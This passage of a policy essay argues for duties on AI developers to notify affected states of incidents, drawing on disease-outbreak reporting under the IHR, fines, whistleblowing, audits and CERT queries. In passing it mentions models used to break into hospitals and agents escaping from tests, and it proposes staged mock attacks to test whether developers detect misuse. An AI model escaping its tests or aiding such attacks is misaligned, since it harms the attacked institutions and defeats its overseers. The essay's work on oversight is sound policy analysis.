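PAHO's staff screened about 1.64 million articles to arrive at those 22 requests, so governments had few questions to answer. National authorities were the first source for 80% of the 118 events that PAHO recorded, which is encouraging, but the figure excludes outbreaks that nobody outside the country heard about.

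The 2024 amendments to the IHR took effect on 19 September 2025. They created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, and required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the treaty. They also gave the WHO a larger role in helping countries obtain vaccines and other health products, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. The WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information when a state refuses its help. States rejected an early alert below the level of a full emergency, although the Ebola panel had suggested one.

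The amendments also created a committee of member states on implementation. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) required the committee to hold its first meeting within a year of the changes taking effect. The committee can advise and help governments but not punish them. The United States and the EU wanted a firmer way to check compliance, while African states argued for the more cooperative version.

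Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds, mostly to protect their sovereignty. A treaty on AI notices could meet the same resistance from the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so affected states have good reason to put a duty to notify in their own laws as well.

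### When the duty falls on a company

A government can fine a company, close its local office or keep its products off the market, none of which the WHO can do to a state. But outsiders can detect an outbreak more easily, because patients go to hospitals and travellers carry the infection abroad. The evidence of an AI incident may exist only in the developer's logs.

Resources notes that the outbreak model also fits a hospital deciding whether to report its own medical errors, and a developer's choice is similar. In the invented case of the eleven hospitals, suppose that telling states Y and Z would cost the developer $10 million in lost contracts and legal fees, and that it has a one in 20 chance of being found out if it stays silent. A developer that cared only about money would report if the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeded $10 million, so the fine would have to be more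 than $200 million. If the chance of discovery rose to one in four, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough.

Developers also care about things outside this calculation. Anthropic, for example, told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, though it had no reason to under this calculation. But a law has to work for the least scrupulous developer, and for the others when they are less scrupulous than usual.

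### Fines and protections

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is one in 20, the expected penalty for staying silent is at most $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly turnover is large enough to matter. For a company with $20 billion in sales, it comes to $600 million, or an expected $30 million at the same odds if regulators imposed the full amount.

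Fines can get companies to file reports, as the millions sent to the CyberTipline each year show. It is less clear whether fines make companies disclose their own failures. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach quiet for a year, although American states already had laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief over the cover-up. His conviction may have worried other security chiefs more than the settlement did.

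A fine that depends on what the company knew also rewards developers for not searching their logs, because they then find nothing to report. A duty to review logs on a schedule would therefore need its own penalty for skipped reviews. The law could also set a much lower penalty for incidents that developers report promptly than for those they hide, so that reporting always costs less than hiding.

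Reporting protections reduce the legal risk of notifying a government, but they can't stop customers from leaving when they read about the incident. In the Omicron case, the damage came from other governments' reactions, which the IHR could not prevent. Protections will therefore probably help most with near misses and technical details that never become news, and less with an event like the Medicare breach, where the developer can expect headlines regardless of legal protections.

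Regulators may also discourage disclosure, as travel bans do. The European AI Office sent its formal questions about the summer's break-ins to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed them. It was right to ask, but if it questions only companies that disclose, their rivals will learn to say less. The meningitis study suggests that regulators could start by inspecting companies that report implausibly little misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber abuse in a year, so a report of no serious misuse from a rival with a similar number of users is as hard to believe as a report of no meningitis from a country in the meningitis belt.

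### Staff who speak out

A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, did much to end the concealment of SARS in Beijing. After the health minister assured reporters in early April 2003 that the disease was under control, Jiang emailed two television stations accusing him of lying. Neither pursued the story, but *Time* magazine published his account on 9 April. The same day, the government let WHO experts inspect Beijing's military hospitals, and by mid-April it had formally listed SARS as a disease that hospitals had to report daily.

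Others have been punished for speaking out. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who died of COVID-19 a month later, for warning colleagues about the new pneumonia in a private chat group.

Insiders have also exposed AI companies, in the German wiki and Tumbler Ridge cases, but both stories came out after the harm. Jiang's email came almost five months after the first SARS case. Whistleblowing is therefore a poor way to deliver warnings, but it makes concealment riskier, which gives companies more reason to report early.

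SB 53 protects certain safety staff who take their concerns to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but its list of recipients does not include foreign governments. An employee who phoned Services Australia would be doing so without that protection. Legislators in a home state could add the contact points of affected states to the list, at least for threats to life and for break-ins that the company has decided not to report. They would need to leave out governments like that of Z, whose police might use a leaked file against their critics.

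### Opening the logs to an auditor

An outside auditor could check whether a developer had reported what it should have. Nobody could read everything, but the auditor could read a random sample of the cases that the developer had reviewed and closed. If 1% of those cases should have led to a notice, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Anthropic's bans for cyber abuse are few enough for an auditor to read every file.

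A sample of reviewed cases can't reveal misuse that the developer's classifiers never flagged. The auditor could test for such misses by staging an incident. For example, it could set up a mock hospital website in a cooperating country, use an ordinary account to have the model attack it, and see whether the developer notices and whom it tells. Campaigners have already tested OpenAI's complaints system in a similar way.

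Comparing two sets of records is cheaper, and it is how researchers discovered that most of Shadowserver's warnings never reached Dutch municipalities. An auditor could likewise compare a developer's list of attacked systems with the notices that CERTs say they received from the developer.

Auditors would see private conversations, and under American law a developer would probably need a new exception to the Stored Communications Act before it could share those conversations. Audits could begin with the developers' own agents, because no customer's messages are involved when an agent escapes from a test. An auditor from the developer's home state might also be too friendly to the local industry, so affected states could ask for a say in choosing the auditors and a summary of the results, without access to the logs.

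### Asking the developer

Outsiders can also detect outbreaks without the government's cooperation. EpiCore, a network of volunteer health experts, helps to check rumours of disease. Between 2018 and 2022 it sent out 622 requests for information and received answers to 398, about 83% of them within 24 hours, according to *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*. Malani and Laxminarayan see such informal surveillance as an important way to spread news of outbreaks that is less likely to discourage governments from reporting.

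The closest equivalent for AI would be independent researchers, rival developers and CERTs that watch for attacks. They can usually see an attack but don't know whose model was behind it, so they need information from the developer. A law could give them a procedure like the one in Article 10. When a CERT finds a suspicious break-in, it would send the frontier developers the address of the attacked system and the times of access. Each developer would have 24 hours to say whether its models had connected to that address.

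In the hospital case, this could have worked even if the developer had noticed nothing. Suppose an engineer at one hospital in Y sees logins at three in the morning and calls the CERT. The CERT sends out its question, and the developer searches its logs for the hospital's address, finds the session, and uses it to identify the other ten hospitals. To keep the incident quiet, the developer would now have to lie to a government in writing, which is much more dangerous for its executives than saying nothing.

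The duty to answer would need limits, because Z's police might ask which users had looked up a protest group's website and call it a cyber investigation. A CERT or clearing house could screen the questions, and a developer could answer only about attacks on the requesting country's own systems, without naming the user. Developers should be able to handle the volume if CERTs filter as strictly as PAHO does, and a rule could cap the number of questions to discourage speculative ones.

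### Help for those who report

The best evidence for any remedy is for offering help to countries that report. In 1996, after a large meningitis epidemic in Africa, the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that cases had passed a set level, so a country had to report to get the vaccine. Laxminarayan and colleagues found that the number of countries reporting then began to rise by about 6% a year, while measles reporting showed no such change. The increase was sharpest outside the meningitis belt, among the countries that had found it easiest not to report.

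The WHO standardised how countries reported meningitis at the same time, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues think it can't explain the whole rise, because better procedures should have helped the belt countries most. They also caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. Weaker evidence from Sierra Leone suggests that reporting gets worse when support is withdrawn. Health workers there reported 92% of outbreaks and other events within 24 hours in 2016 but only 81% in 2017, and *Revitalization of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sierra Leone* suggests that the WHO's withdrawal of staff and logistical support was a likely reason.

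Compensation has been harder to organise. The Ebola panel suggested insurance that would pay countries for the economic damage that follows a report. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) dismissed the panel's proposals on the IHR as largely "old, ineffective ideas". The World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme in 2017, mainly to fund outbreak response. Its conditions were so strict that the insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, and paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020.

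A frontier developer needs help that only the affected state can supply, rather than vaccines or insurance money. The state's CERT can confirm whether an intruder got in and find victims whose names the developer doesn't know. An agency that answers these questions quickly saves the developer's investigators time and helps the developer avoid publishing a mistake. A government could promise this help to any company that reports within the deadline, and could agree with the company on the wording and date of the public announcement.

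Poorer affected states need help to receive notices. The IHR require every state to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks, but by November 2014 only 64 had told the WHO that they had done so. Another 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied. A duty to keep an office open for AI notices would probably also go unmet in countries that can't pay for one. Developers could be required to contribute, in proportion to their sales, to a fund for training and night staff, so that a hospital in a country like Z has someone to call when a warning comes.
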